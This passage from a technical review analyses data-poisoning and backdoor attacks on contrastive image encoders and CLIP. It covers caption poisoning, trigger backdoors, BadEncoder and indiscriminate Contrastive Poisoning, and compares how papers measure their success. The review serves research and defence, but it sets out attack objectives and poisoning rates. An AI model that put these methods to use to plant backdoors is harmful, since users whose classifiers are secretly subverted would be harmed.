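Success on Facemask is also a weaker result than success on the other tasks. Facemask has only two classes, so any error on the target is the error the attacker wanted. On STL10, an attack that makes the classifier label a ship as a horse fails if the attacker wanted "deer". The classifier on a clean encoder got only about 5% of Facemask test images wrong, so the Facemask result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the attacker only needs to push the target's embedding across one boundary, rather than place it accurately.

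The objective averages over all the attacker's targets, so it allows several attacks at once. When Liu and colleagues attacked all three tasks through the same CIFAR-10 encoder, with a separate 1% of poison for each, the success rates were again 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. Success fell when the three tasks shared a total of 1%.

Later researchers have retested the backdoor version of this attack, which targets any image with a trigger instead of a single input, with conflicting results. Dai and colleagues pretrained encoders on CIFAR-10 with four algorithms, and the attack's success rate for the target class "truck" never rose above the 10% expected by chance. They think the many clean pictures of trucks in the pretraining data interfere with the association that the attacker wants to create.

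Other results count against that explanation. Liu and colleagues did well on STL10, even though nine of its ten classes, including trucks, also occur in CIFAR-10. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, pretrained encoders on 100 ImageNet classes and tested the same backdoor version. It succeeded for 76.7% of triggered images when the downstream task used the same 100 classes, and for 53.2% when the task used 100 others. Clean pictures of the target class evidently don't always defeat the attack, so another difference in the set-up may explain the failure that Dai and colleagues observed.

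### From a nearby embedding to a wrong answer

The similarity objective helps the attacker only if the classifier assigns the target label to an input embedded near the target class. A linear probe computes a score $w_j^{\top} f(x') + b_j$ for each class $j$ and chooses the class with the highest score. The attack succeeds if $y'$ scores highest, which depends on the weights $w_j$ and offsets $b_j$ that the user's training produces.

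A two-dimensional example shows why no fixed level of similarity is enough. Suppose speed limit signs lie at 0° and stop signs at 60°, and the classifier separates them at 30°. If poisoning moves one stop sign from 60° to 35°, its similarity to the speed limit signs rises from 0.5 to 0.82, but the classifier still classifies it as a stop sign. Suppose another encoder places stop signs at 120°, with the boundary at 60°. Moving one to 55° gives a similarity of only 0.57, but the attack succeeds. The boundary doesn't exist until a user trains a classifier, and its position depends partly on where the other classes lie.

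Liu and colleagues found a gap between placement and classification when they broke down their STL10 results by target class. For each of the ten classes, they ran nine trials, with one target input from each of the other classes. All nine attacks succeeded for most target classes, but only five succeeded for "monkey" (a rate of 0.56) and one for "dog" (0.11). They attribute these failures to the downstream classifier, which recognised only 54.2% of real monkeys and 49.5% of real dogs, compared with an average of 71.5% over all classes. A classifier that often gets real dogs wrong may also fail to label a picture "dog" when the encoder has placed it among them.

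This explains the monkey results well, since the attack succeeded about as often as the classifier recognised a real monkey. It explains the dog results less well. If the nine targets had behaved like randomly chosen dogs, we would expect four or five successes, and would see one or none only about 2% of the time. It also doesn't explain the successful classes, because the classifier assigned the poisoned targets to them more reliably than it usually recognises genuine members.

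One possible reason is that the objective draws the target towards the centre of the references, while real members of the class are spread around that centre. When the centre lies well inside the region that the classifier assigns to the class, a target placed there gets the label more reliably than an average member. But if dogs and cats overlap so much that the centre of the dogs falls on the cat side of the boundary, a target placed there will be labelled a cat nearly every time, and the attack will fail even though it did well on its objective. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation, and nine trials per class are too few to settle it.

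Success also depends on the target's true class. Deer, birds and dogs were easier to attack than ships and aeroplanes. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the encoder represents some classes more robustly. The objective has no term for the true class, so it doesn't measure whether the target has moved away from that class. A closer measure of success would subtract the target's similarity to its true class from its similarity to the target class. Even this would match the classifier's decision only if the user assigned each image to the class whose members were most similar to it.

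Zhang and colleagues address another weakness of the objective in their own backdoor attack. Training on a false pair can move either member, as with captions, so the reference may drift away from its class towards the trigger. The two embeddings then end up close together in a place where the classifier no longer recognises the reference either. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second term,

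$$\max\; s(f_o, f_e) + \lambda\, s(f_o, f_{\mathrm{cls}}),$$

where $f_o$ is the embedding of the reference object, $f_e$ that of the trigger and $f_{\mathrm{cls}}$ the centre of the target class. The first term ties the trigger to the reference, and the second ties the reference to its class. The attacker can't set the weight $\lambda$ inside the victim's training, but can approximate it through the share of poisoning images that serve the second purpose, which is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, this is one image in five. The second term raised the success rate. It makes the link between placement and classification more reliable, but the classifier still has to recognise the centre of the class.

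Carlini and Terzis took pairs of ImageNet images and plotted the similarity of their CLIP embeddings against the probability that the two images belong to the same class. The relationship was roughly exponential, so each equal step in similarity multiplied the probability by about the same factor. Similarity is therefore informative on average for ordinary images, whose embeddings reflect what they show. But training has pulled a poisoned target's embedding away from those of similar images, so the relationship may not hold for it.

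### Targeted attacks through captions

For captioned images, Carlini and Terzis define success by the classifier's output. In their view, the attacker can at most control the embedding and must then "hope" for the misclassification. A zero-shot classifier makes this error when the image is more similar to the description of the attacker's class than to any other description on the user's list.

In their main 2021 experiment, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models on captioned photographs from the internet. They picked random target images, gave each a random target class from the 1,000 in ImageNet, and counted how often the model assigned the image to that class. With three false image-caption pairs among 3 million, this happened 40% of the time under zero-shot classification, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. If the 40% stands for about 13 of the 32 models, the true rate could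 be roughly 25% to 60%. With 15 false pairs among 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. They used a ResNet-50 image encoder, and each model took around 100 GPU-hours to train on the smaller dataset and 600 on the larger.

Recent papers report higher success rates, but on less data and with more poison. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacked 24 target images with 35 false captions each, in a dataset of a million pairs. A caption that names the right class may describe a scene that has little to do with it, such as a basketball hoop on the side of a rural home. The attack therefore selects and rewrites captions so that the background also suits the class, and the paper reports that the new captions' text embeddings cluster more tightly around the class centre. The poisoned model assigned the chosen class to 23 of the 24 images, compared with 15 under an earlier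 method and none without an attack.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, tested targeted poisoning to evaluate a defence. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 93.75% of the time on a million pairs, and 75% and 68.75% of the time on two other datasets. These rates are all multiples of 6.25%, as we would expect if there were 16 targets. The paper gives the share of poisoned data as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another. Even the lower figure is 500 times the share in Carlini and Terzis's experiment with three pairs, so the higher success rates don't show that the attack has become more efficient.

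Both teams used a ResNet-50 image encoder, as Carlini and Terzis had done, and trained on at most a million pairs. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million, so we can't infer from these experiments how many false pairs it would take to move one image's embedding in an encoder trained at that scale.

A result from Yao and colleagues also bears on the failures with dogs and monkeys. On a second dataset, their clean model had a zero-shot accuracy of only 11%, yet the attack succeeded for 22 of the 24 images, so an inaccurate classifier doesn't always protect the target. This is probably because the two attacks move the target's embedding towards different things. Composite pictures bring the target close to other pictures, and the attack works only if the classifier recognises those pictures. False captions bring it close to text about the class, which is the kind of text a zero-shot classifier compares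 images with. This second attack can therefore succeed even if the model has never learned to connect real pictures of the class with its name.

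## Backdoors when no label names the target

In contrastive training, no false label determines which class a backdoor's trigger will be associated with, so "the backdoor works" can mean at least three different things.

Let $x \oplus t$ be the image $x$ with the trigger $t$ added. A backdoor may make the embeddings of triggered images resemble one another, whatever the images show. It may place them near the embeddings of a class $y'$ the attacker has chosen. Or it may lead a downstream classifier $h$ to assign triggered images to that class, so that $h(x \oplus t) = y'$ for most images $x$.

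One of these can hold without the others. For example, an encoder could map all triggered photographs to a part of the sphere that no class occupies. A linear probe would probably still give them all one label, because it divides the whole space among its classes, but the attacker couldn't know in advance which label.

### Triggered images that resemble one another

Carlini and Terzis extended their caption attack to a backdoor by putting a small checkerboard patch on many different images and pairing each with a caption for the attacker's class. With 300 such pairs among 3 million (0.01%), zero-shot classifiers assigned images with the patch to the attacker's class 50% of the time, although the backdoor sometimes failed on linear probes. Their attack on single images had reached a 40% success rate with only three pairs, but a backdoor has to work on images the model has never seen, so the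 model must learn the patch rather than memorise one photograph.

Measuring this success rate was expensive. One model can hold many targeted attacks at once but only one backdoor, so testing three levels of poisoning with 32 models each took nearly 10,000 GPU-hours. For their further experiments, Carlini and Terzis replaced the success rate with a less noisy measure, the backdoor z-score, and trained only eight models per setting. It is

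$$z = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle f(u \oplus t),\, f(v \oplus t)\rangle \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,\langle f(u),\, f(v)\rangle}{\sigma},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are random images and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the similarity between two clean images. The score is therefore the extra similarity that the trigger gives to a pair of images, in units of the normal variation between pairs.

In one poisoned model, pairs of clean images typically had a cosine similarity near 0.1, and pairs of triggered images had 0.78. Carlini and Terzis describe the difference of 0.68 as five standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.136. Their printed formula instead divides by the variance, about 0.0185, which would give a score of about 37. But the scores they report for their largest models lie between 5.1 and 5.9, so they seem to have meant the standard deviation. Since cosine similarity can't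 exceed 1, no trigger could score above about 6.6 in this model.

The score doesn't depend on where the triggered images gather, whether among speed limit signs, among dogs or far from every clean image. If all embeddings have length one and $m$ is the mean embedding of the triggered images, the expected similarity between two of them is $m \cdot m$, the squared length of $m$, which doesn't depend on its direction. A value of 0.78 means that $m$ has a length of about 0.88, so their embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

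Carlini and Terzis use the z-score as a substitute for the success rate because images with similar embeddings usually belong to the same class. This implies at most that triggered images share a label. We can expect that label to be the attacker's only because the poisoned captions named the attacker's class. The two measures can still differ. At 0.01% poisoning, the similarity of triggered pairs was already five standard deviations above normal, but zero-shot classifiers assigned triggered images to the attacker's class only half the time.

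The score is better suited to showing whether a model has learned the trigger at all. Models with 1 million parameters never did. With the same poison, models with 5 million parameters scored 5.4 in some training runs, which indicates a tight cluster, and 0.3 in others, which indicates almost none. The z-score also depends on where the patch is placed in both the training and test images. With 75 poisoned images and the patch always in the upper left corner, the score was 2.5 for test images with the patch in that corner, and lower when it was elsewhere. When the 75 training images had the patch in random places, the score was close to zero, but with more than about 300 poisoned images, random placement worked better.

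An encoder in which a backdoor fails can still contain a good watermark, because a dataset's owner only needs triggered images to resemble one another, not to receive any particular class. Dai and colleagues found in their watermarking study that triggered images clustered densely whatever they originally showed, even when the attack success rate was low. To check for the watermark, the owner sends clean and triggered images to a suspect model and tests whether its responses differ by more than chance would explain. Dai and colleagues designed versions of this test for embeddings, class probabilities and bare class labels, and concluded that four of the six attacks they examined could serve as watermarks.

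### Counting false positives

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested how a downstream classifier labels images containing a trigger. They used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and pasted a small coloured square onto half the training images of one class, such as Rottweilers. This poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the data. After pretraining, they fitted a linear probe on 1% of the labelled images and pasted the square onto every validation image. They then counted false positives, the images of other classes that the probe labelled "Rottweiler".

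This attack takes both crops in a pair from a genuine picture of a Rottweiler with a coloured square added, so it uses no false pairs, unlike the attacks with captions or composite pictures. Saha and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns the square as a feature of Rottweilers that is easy to recognise because its appearance hardly varies. When they changed the training so that only one crop in each pair could show the trigger, the average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52, compared with 23 for a clean encoder. This counts against the alternative explanation that the attack works by pairing a crop that shows the trigger with one that doesn't.

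The attack was repeated with ten classes, each with its own trigger, and several training algorithms. The validation set has 50 images per class, so 4,950 images from the other classes could become false positives. With BYOL, the number of false positives ranged from 289 (5.8%) for "vacuum cleaner" to 3,682 (74%) for "gas mask" and averaged 1,442 (29%). The average was 461 (9%) for MoCo v2, which keeps a long queue of negatives, and 830 (17%) for MSF, a relative of BYOL that also pulls each image towards its nearest neighbours. Each class had a different trigger, so we can't tell whether the class or the trigger's pattern caused the large differences within each algorithm.

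Saha and colleagues also recorded how often the probe still classified triggered images correctly, and they tested the trigger on a clean encoder. The table gives four of their results.

| Algorithm and target class | Accuracy on triggered images, clean encoder | Accuracy on triggered images, poisoned encoder | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
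| BYOL, gas mask | 53.0% | 19.0% | 70 | 3,682 |
| BYOL, vacuum cleaner | 53.5% | 42.0% | 126 | 289 |
| MSF, ambulance | 54.5% | 34.7% | 24 | 2,520 |
| MSF, Rottweiler | 53.9% | 38.8% | 15 | 14 |

Counting only false positives misses most of the trigger's effect for both "Rottweiler" and "vacuum cleaner". In the last row, the attack fails by that measure because the poisoned encoder led to no more false "Rottweiler" predictions than the clean one. But the poison lowered accuracy on triggered images by 15 points, or about 750 additional errors among 5,000 images, all of them predictions of other classes. For "vacuum cleaner", errors rose by about 570, only 163 of them predictions of the target class.

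### Near misses

An experiment on the full 1,000-class ImageNet suggests that some of the missing images may have gone to classes similar to the target. Saha and colleagues put the trigger on every training image of a Rottweiler, 0.1% of the data, and pretrained with MoCo v2. The probe then mislabelled 1,013 triggered images as Rottweilers, compared with 52 for a clean encoder. This is only about 2% of the validation images, but the five classes with the most false positives were all dogs: Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler.

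A Doberman counts as a hit if the attacker wanted a camera to report a dog where there is none, but not if the attacker wanted it to report a Rottweiler. The user's list of classes also matters. A user who sorts pictures into "dog", "cat" and "other" would put all five breeds in the same class, so the embedding that was a miss for a user with 1,000 classes would be a hit for this user.

A looser rule needs a baseline that uses the same rule. More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so if we accept any dog, more than a tenth of errors spread evenly over the classes would count as successes. It also matters whether the researcher chooses the rule before or after seeing the results. In another experiment, Saha and colleagues chose a broad target beforehand, putting one trigger on a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes, from Persian cats to jaguars. Five of the ten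 classes with the most false positives were then cats, led by Egyptian cat (1,538), tabby cat (608) and tiger cat (561), and these counted as hits by the attacker's own criterion.

When the user has no class that matches the target, the attack can at best push triggered images into a similar class. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) introduced CTRL, an attack whose trigger slightly strengthens certain frequencies in an image's colours. This changes the whole image, so almost any crop retains the trigger. When they targeted "truck" during pretraining and the downstream task had no "truck" class, triggered images tended to be classified as buses, pickup trucks or trains.

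Li and colleagues measured success by the loss of accuracy, rather than by a target class, when the class lists differed. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100 and a classifier for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 55.7% on clean images and 20.5% on triggered ones. This drop shows that the trigger does harm, but not which classes the classifier assigns to the triggered images. Accuracy would be 10% whether the classifier put them all in one of the ten classes or guessed at random.

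### Targets discovered after deployment

An attacker can also wait to see what the trigger does. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022) added a frequency trigger to the automobile images in CIFAR-10 and pretrained encoders on the poisoned data. They then trained classifiers for three downstream tasks, including GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset whose 43 classes do not include "automobile".

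Yue and colleagues applied the trigger to see which sign it produced only after they had trained the classifier. With a SimCLR encoder, 95.6% of triggered images became "speed limit 30". With MoCo v2, 94.6% became "speed limit 100". Clean encoders gave those labels to 12.6% and 8.4% of triggered images. The backdoor was very consistent in each case, but the attacker had no way to choose the sign, and so couldn't have relied on making a car slow down to 30 rather than speed up to 100.

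What Yue and colleagues measured is, in effect,

$$\max_{y}\; \Pr\big[h(x \oplus t) = y\big],$$

the share of triggered images in whichever class is the most common. It needs no target, but it can never be zero. With 43 classes, the most common one must contain at least 2.3% of the images, and usually contains more because classifiers don't spread their answers evenly. This hardly matters for a result of 95%, but a rate of 10% would be weak evidence of a backdoor. A researcher could remove the bias by finding the most common class on one set of triggered images and measuring its share on another.

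On STL-10, which has a car class, the trigger produced "car" in more than 99% of cases. Yue and colleagues conclude that the attack is targeted when the pretraining data and the downstream task share the relevant class, and untargeted otherwise.

The word "untargeted" has had other meanings in this research. Li and colleagues use it for attacks that they measure by lost accuracy. Saha and colleagues use it for an attack that put one trigger on 5% of the training images, chosen at random from all classes, so that the trigger was not tied to any one class. On average over five triggers, accuracy on triggered images fell from 46.6% with a clean encoder to 41.7%. Most of this loss came from a single trigger, which lowered accuracy by 16 points, while the other four lowered it by about 2 points on average. In their figures for MoCo v2, the targeted attack caused a loss of about the same size,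 4.5 points, with a tenth of the poison, although Saha and colleagues write that the untargeted loss was much lower than the targeted one. A trigger evidently does more damage when it always appears with the same class.

### Measuring nearness to the chosen class

False positives depend on a classifier, so several researchers have tried to measure directly whether triggered images lie near the target class. Li and colleagues take 800 clean images from each class of CIFAR-10 and make ten altered copies of each image. For each triggered image, they find the 100 copies with the closest embeddings and calculate the share that belong to the target class. They call the average share over 1,000 triggered images the entanglement ratio.

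As Li and colleagues made the trigger stronger, this ratio rose to 100% and then fell back to zero. They attribute the fall to the trigger dominating the embedding, which separates triggered images from real members of the target class. The attack success rate also rose and fell, but it fell later. At some trigger strengths, the classifier therefore still gave triggered images the target label after many of their nearest neighbours no longer belonged to the target class. They attribute this delay to the classifier dividing the whole space into regions, so that an image can move some way from a class before it crosses a boundary.

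The attacker may use a different trigger strength at test time than in the training data. Li and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with a trigger of strength 50, which is hard to see. With SimCLR, the attack's success rate was 36% when the test images had a trigger of the same strength and 99% when the strength was 250. The encoder was the same, so a success rate means little unless we know the trigger's strength at test time.

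*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares centres instead of neighbours. It divides the cosine similarity between the mean embeddings of the triggered images and the target class by the average similarity among all classes. The division is meant to allow for encoders that place all classes close together, but it makes the measure unstable when the classes are well separated. A similarity of 0.6 gives a value of 3 if the average among classes is 0.2, but 30 if the average is 0.02.

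This measure complements the z-score because the similarity between centres depends on the direction of the triggered images' mean embedding $m$, while the z-score depends on its length. Suppose half the triggered images lie 60° to one side of the target class's centre and half lie 60° to the other side. Their mean points at the centre, so the similarity between centres is 1, although each image has a similarity of only 0.5 with the target centre. The triggered images' average similarity to one another is 0.25, so their scatter would be visible in the z-score.

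Sun and colleagues also use nearness to the target to design the trigger. Leaving out the random alterations, their attacker looks for the parameters $\psi$ of a network $g_\psi$, which adds a faint, image-specific pattern, that solve

$$\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[s\big(f_{\theta^*}(g_\psi(x)),\, f_{\theta^*}(x_r)\big)\big], \qquad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(X \cup g_\psi(X_r);\,\theta\big).$$

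Here $x$ is any image, $x_r$ is a reference image from the target class, and $X_r$ is the set of such images. As in the targeted attack with composite pictures, the inner problem is the victim's training. Sun and colleagues train their own encoder as a stand-in for the victim's. They alternate between training it on the poisoned data and adjusting the trigger, and rely on the trigger also working on the victim's encoder.

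In 2025, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, addressed a different obstacle, the original content of the triggered image. A picture of a panda with a trigger may stay near other pandas because the encoder still responds to the panda. If $u$ is the embedding of a reference image, scaled to length one, and $v$ is that of the triggered image, we can split $v$ into a part along $u$ and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it:

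$$v = \alpha u + v_{\perp}, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^{2} + \|v_{\perp}\|^{2}}}.$$

Chen and colleagues use "alignment" for an increase in $\alpha$ and "noise compression" for a decrease in $\|v_\perp\|$. They argue that earlier attacks pursued only alignment. For embeddings of length one, however, $\alpha^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2 = 1$, so the two are equivalent. If $\alpha$ rises from 0.8 to 0.95, $\|v_\perp\|$ has to fall from 0.6 to about 0.31.

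The two attacks differ mainly in how they poison the data. Saha and colleagues put the trigger only on pictures of the target class, so training never teaches the model to ignore other content, such as a panda, when the trigger is present. Noisy Alignment puts the trigger on unrelated pictures and combines each with a reference image, so training pulls a triggered picture of a panda towards the target class. This is closer to what the attacker needs later, when the trigger will appear on pictures of other things.

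### What the poison adds

A trigger can produce the target class without any poisoning. Changing an image so that a clean model misclassifies it is a separate, well-known attack, and a trigger optimised to resemble the target class may work the same way. Chen and colleagues report that the optimised triggers of Sun and colleagues do this, succeeding 80% to 90% of the time on encoders without a backdoor.

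On CIFAR-10 with a MoCo v2 encoder, Sun and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 99.1%. This fell to 13.1% after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the rate on a clean encoder, apparently by subtracting it. On ImageNet-100 the adjustment was smaller, from 45.1% to 34.0%.

Sun and colleagues' own results seem to contradict Chen and colleagues' claim. The success rates they list for encoders without a backdoor are about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100, as expected from chance. But these figures may come from images without the optimised trigger, since a classifier that works normally would also assign about a tenth of ordinary CIFAR-10 images to each class. Chen and colleagues' claim is plausible because Sun and colleagues describe tentacle-like patterns in the trigger for the target class "nautilus", a sea creature.

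In either case, the success rate on the poisoned encoder alone doesn't measure what the poison did. For that we need the difference

$$\Pr\big[h_{\text{poisoned}}(x \oplus t) = y'\big] - \Pr\big[h_{\text{clean}}(x \oplus t) = y'\big].$$

Applied to Saha and colleagues' counts, this comparison lowers the apparent success rate for "vacuum cleaner" with BYOL from 5.8% to 3.3%, and makes almost no difference for "gas mask". The comparison matters even more for a watermark. If triggered images also cluster in an encoder trained on other data, the dataset's owner could accuse someone who never used the dataset.

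Published success rates for one attack differ widely, even with the same measure. The table shows the percentage of triggered images classified as the target class on ImageNet-100 for three training algorithms. These percentages are not adjusted for a clean encoder.

| Attack | Tested by | Poisoned share | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured square | Saha and colleagues | 0.5% | not tested | 29.1 | not tested |
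| Coloured square | Li and colleagues | 1% | 10.2 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Coloured square | Sun and colleagues | 1% | 6.2 | 13.9 | 13.1 |
| Coloured square | Chen and colleagues | 0.5% | 33.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 |
| CTRL | Li and colleagues | 1% | 20.4 | 37.9 | 39.2 |
| CTRL | Sun and colleagues | 1% | 46.6 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| CTRL | Chen and colleagues | 0.5% | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| Optimised trigger | Sun and colleagues | 1% | 96.5 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
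| Optimised trigger | Chen and colleagues | 0.5% | 51.0 | 77.6 | 31.6 |
| Noisy Alignment | Chen and colleagues | 0.5% | 64.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 |

For the coloured square with BYOL, the success rate ranges from 8% to 70%. The amount of poison can't explain this range, because the highest rate came from the smaller share. The experiments differed in other ways. For example, Li and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, and Chen and colleagues' BYOL classifier was 80% accurate on clean images, compared with 62% for Saha and colleagues'.

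For CTRL, the likely cause is blurring, which many trainers include among the random alterations. Blurring can remove the fine image frequencies that carry CTRL's trigger. Sun and colleagues found that adding it lowered CTRL's success rate with SimSiam from 35.6% to 1.0%, while their own attack stayed at about 99%. Chen and colleagues found that removing it on CIFAR-10 raised CTRL's rate with SimCLR from 22.0% to 81.1%.

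The optimised trigger lost more than half its success rate with SimSiam when Chen and colleagues tested it. Blurring doesn't explain the drop, but they used half as much poison, which may explain part of it. In each of these papers, the inventors of the newest attack ran the tests, so they had more reason to find good settings for it than for its rivals.

Dai and colleagues, who had no attack of their own to promote, compared six attacks on the same datasets and four training algorithms. They rate the optimised trigger and Noisy Alignment as the least sensitive to both the dataset and the algorithm, the coloured square as heavily dependent on the dataset, and CTRL as heavily dependent on both. Their rating of CTRL agrees with the table. They also tested the two earlier attacks that use composite pictures, and consider them unsuitable for planting a backdoor in the encoder itself because their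 success depends so much on the downstream task.

### Attackers who train the encoder themselves

All of these attackers can only add data and must leave the training to someone else. An attacker who publishes a finished encoder has more control. BadEncoder, which Jia, Liu and Gong presented in 2022, starts from a clean encoder and modifies it. In the simplified form that Chen and colleagues give, the attacker minimises

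$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[1 - s\big(f_\theta(x \oplus t),\, f_\theta(x_r)\big)\big].$$

The first term keeps the encoder useful. The second trains the encoder to place triggered images near reference images of the target class, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on random crops to bring them together. Unlike a poisoner, an attacker who starts from a finished encoder can also check where it places speed limit signs and map triggered images there.

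An attacker using BadEncoder controls the encoder's training but not the user's classifier. In Chen and colleagues' tests, BadEncoder had success rates of 94% to 98% on ImageNet-100 but only about 65% to 82% on CIFAR-10. They describe attacks of this type as a theoretical upper bound for data poisoning, yet their own poisoning attack did better than BadEncoder on CIFAR-10 with three of the four training algorithms. Controlling the training should make it easier to place the embeddings, so the results suggest that something besides placement also limits the success rate.

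An attacker who controls the training can also choose how tightly the embeddings of triggered images cluster. Some defences search for very tight clusters because they are conspicuous. Dai and colleagues describe an attack by Tao and colleagues that avoids forming one by making the distribution of triggered embeddings match that of clean ones. If triggered images are spread as widely as real speed limit signs, they will have a lower z-score than a tight cluster, although a classifier may label them "speed limit" just as often.

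## Indiscriminate poisoning: making the representation worse

Some attackers have no target input, trigger or chosen class, and just want the encoder to be bad. We can't judge their success by the contrastive loss, because an encoder can have a low loss and still not be useful.

In their 2022 definition, He and colleagues therefore judge the encoder $f_p$, trained on poisoned images $X_p$, by a linear probe $z_p$ fitted on clean, labelled data $D$:

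$$f_p \in \arg\min_{f}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}(f;\,X_p), \qquad z_p \in \arg\min_{z}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(z \circ f_p;\,D).$$

The lower the accuracy of $z_p \circ f_p$ on test images for that task, the more successful the attack. The attacker may alter every training image, but can change each colour value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, so that people don't notice. The attacker cannot change the labels, the network or the training procedure.

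This definition has no target class, so it avoids the near misses that make it hard to judge whether a backdoor attack succeeded. But it doesn't specify how far accuracy has to fall or what to compare it with.

### Useless to one learner, useful to another

Earlier indiscriminate attacks on deep networks targeted supervised training. In one of them, Unlearnable Examples, the attacker adds noise that makes the labels easier to predict. Leaving out the limit on its size, the noise $\delta$ solves

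$$\min_{\delta}\,\min_{h}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(h(x+\delta(x)),\,y\big)\big].$$

The attacker and the victim minimise the same loss. Because the noise predicts the label, the classifier learns to recognise the noise and learns little about what the pictures show. It then fails on clean images, which don't contain the noise.

He and colleagues trained two models on a version of CIFAR-10 with this noise. A supervised classifier was right on only 19.9% of clean test images, where guessing would give 10%. But a SimCLR encoder with a linear probe reached 91.3%, almost the same as the 91.8% it reached after training on clean images.

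They attribute the difference to the structure of the noise. Images of the same class receive similar noise, so a classifier can predict the class from the noise. SimCLR trains without class labels and has to pick out the other copy of the same photograph. Noise shared by all ships would narrow the candidates to ships, about a tenth of the batch, but the encoder would still have to use the pictures' content to tell the ships apart.

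Later tests suggest that He and colleagues were too broad in concluding that a victim can evade all earlier indiscriminate attacks by training contrastively and using labels only for the probe. In 2024, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues trained SimCLR on six poisons designed for supervised learning (*Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense*). On CIFAR-10, four of them lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. But CUDA, which applies a different filter to the images of each class, lowered it from 90.6% to 66.6%, and from 71.0% to 26.1% on ImageNet-100. CUDA's pattern follows the class labels too, so ignoring labels doesn't guarantee protection.

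The absence of labels may also explain less of SimCLR's resistance than it seems to. Contrastive training usually uses stronger random alterations than supervised training does, and these can disrupt the noise. Styborski and colleagues tested supervised training with the stronger alterations. Averaging their ImageNet-100 results over the six poisons gives an accuracy of 15% for ordinary supervised training, 38% with the stronger alterations, and 51% for SimCLR. The alterations alone therefore produced 23 of the 36 points of improvement.

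Styborski and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters and the alterations don't. They base this on the similarity between embeddings of poisoned images from the same class, which was 0.78 without the alterations and 0.79 with them, compared with 0.47 for SimCLR. That is good evidence about how the encoder arranges poisoned images, but the accuracies show that the alterations also help.

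### Making the pairs too easy to match

To poison a contrastive learner, He and colleagues applied the idea behind Unlearnable Examples to the contrastive task. In their attack, Contrastive Poisoning, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\,\{x_i+\delta(x_i)\}\big)\big], \qquad \|\delta(x)\|_\infty \le \frac{8}{255}.$$

The attacker alternates between training an encoder of their own and adjusting the noise to lower that encoder's loss further. The noise has to survive random cropping and colour changes, so the attacker accounts for them when adjusting it. An encoder can then use the noise to match two copies of a photograph without learning what the photograph shows. The noise is a shortcut, like the colours that two crops share, but colour distortion doesn't remove it.

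The embeddings support this explanation. In an encoder trained on the poisoned images, the cosine distance between two copies of a poisoned image was always close to zero, while for a clean image it could be as large as one. The encoder had learned to keep the two copies close together, a property called alignment, only for images that contain the noise.

He and colleagues made two versions of the attack. The first gives every image its own noise and needs no labels. The second adds one pattern to all images of a class, so the attacker needs labels even though the victim trains without them. The table shows the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-10 after three kinds of contrastive training. It also includes random noise of the same maximum size and adversarial poisoning, a supervised attack whose noise makes a classifier assign an image to the wrong class.

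| Poison | Algorithm used to make it | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| Random noise | – | 90.4 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| Unlearnable Examples | supervised | 91.3 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| Adversarial poisoning | supervised | 81.5 | 80.3 | 78.6 |
| Own noise for each image | SimCLR | 44.9 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| Own noise for each image | MoCo v2 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 71.1 |
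| Own noise for each image | BYOL | 65.1 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| One pattern per class | SimCLR | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| One pattern per class | MoCo v2 | 60.9 | 61.9 | 59.5 |
| One pattern per class | BYOL | 60.7 | 61.8 | 56.9 |

Random noise lowers accuracy by less than 2 points, so the damage comes from the design of the noise, not its size. The strongest attack reduces accuracy to 44.9%, but only if the attacker correctly guesses that the victim will use SimCLR. A victim who trains on the same images with BYOL still gets 85.4% accuracy. He et al. suggest that MoCo and BYOL are harder to poison because they compare the encoder's output with that of a second, slowly updated copy, so the noise has to make two views match through both networks.

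The version with one pattern per class does less damage in its best case, but the damage is similar whichever algorithm the victim uses. An attacker who knows the labels can therefore use it without knowing the algorithm. This version also works on supervised classifiers, lowering their accuracy to about 10%.

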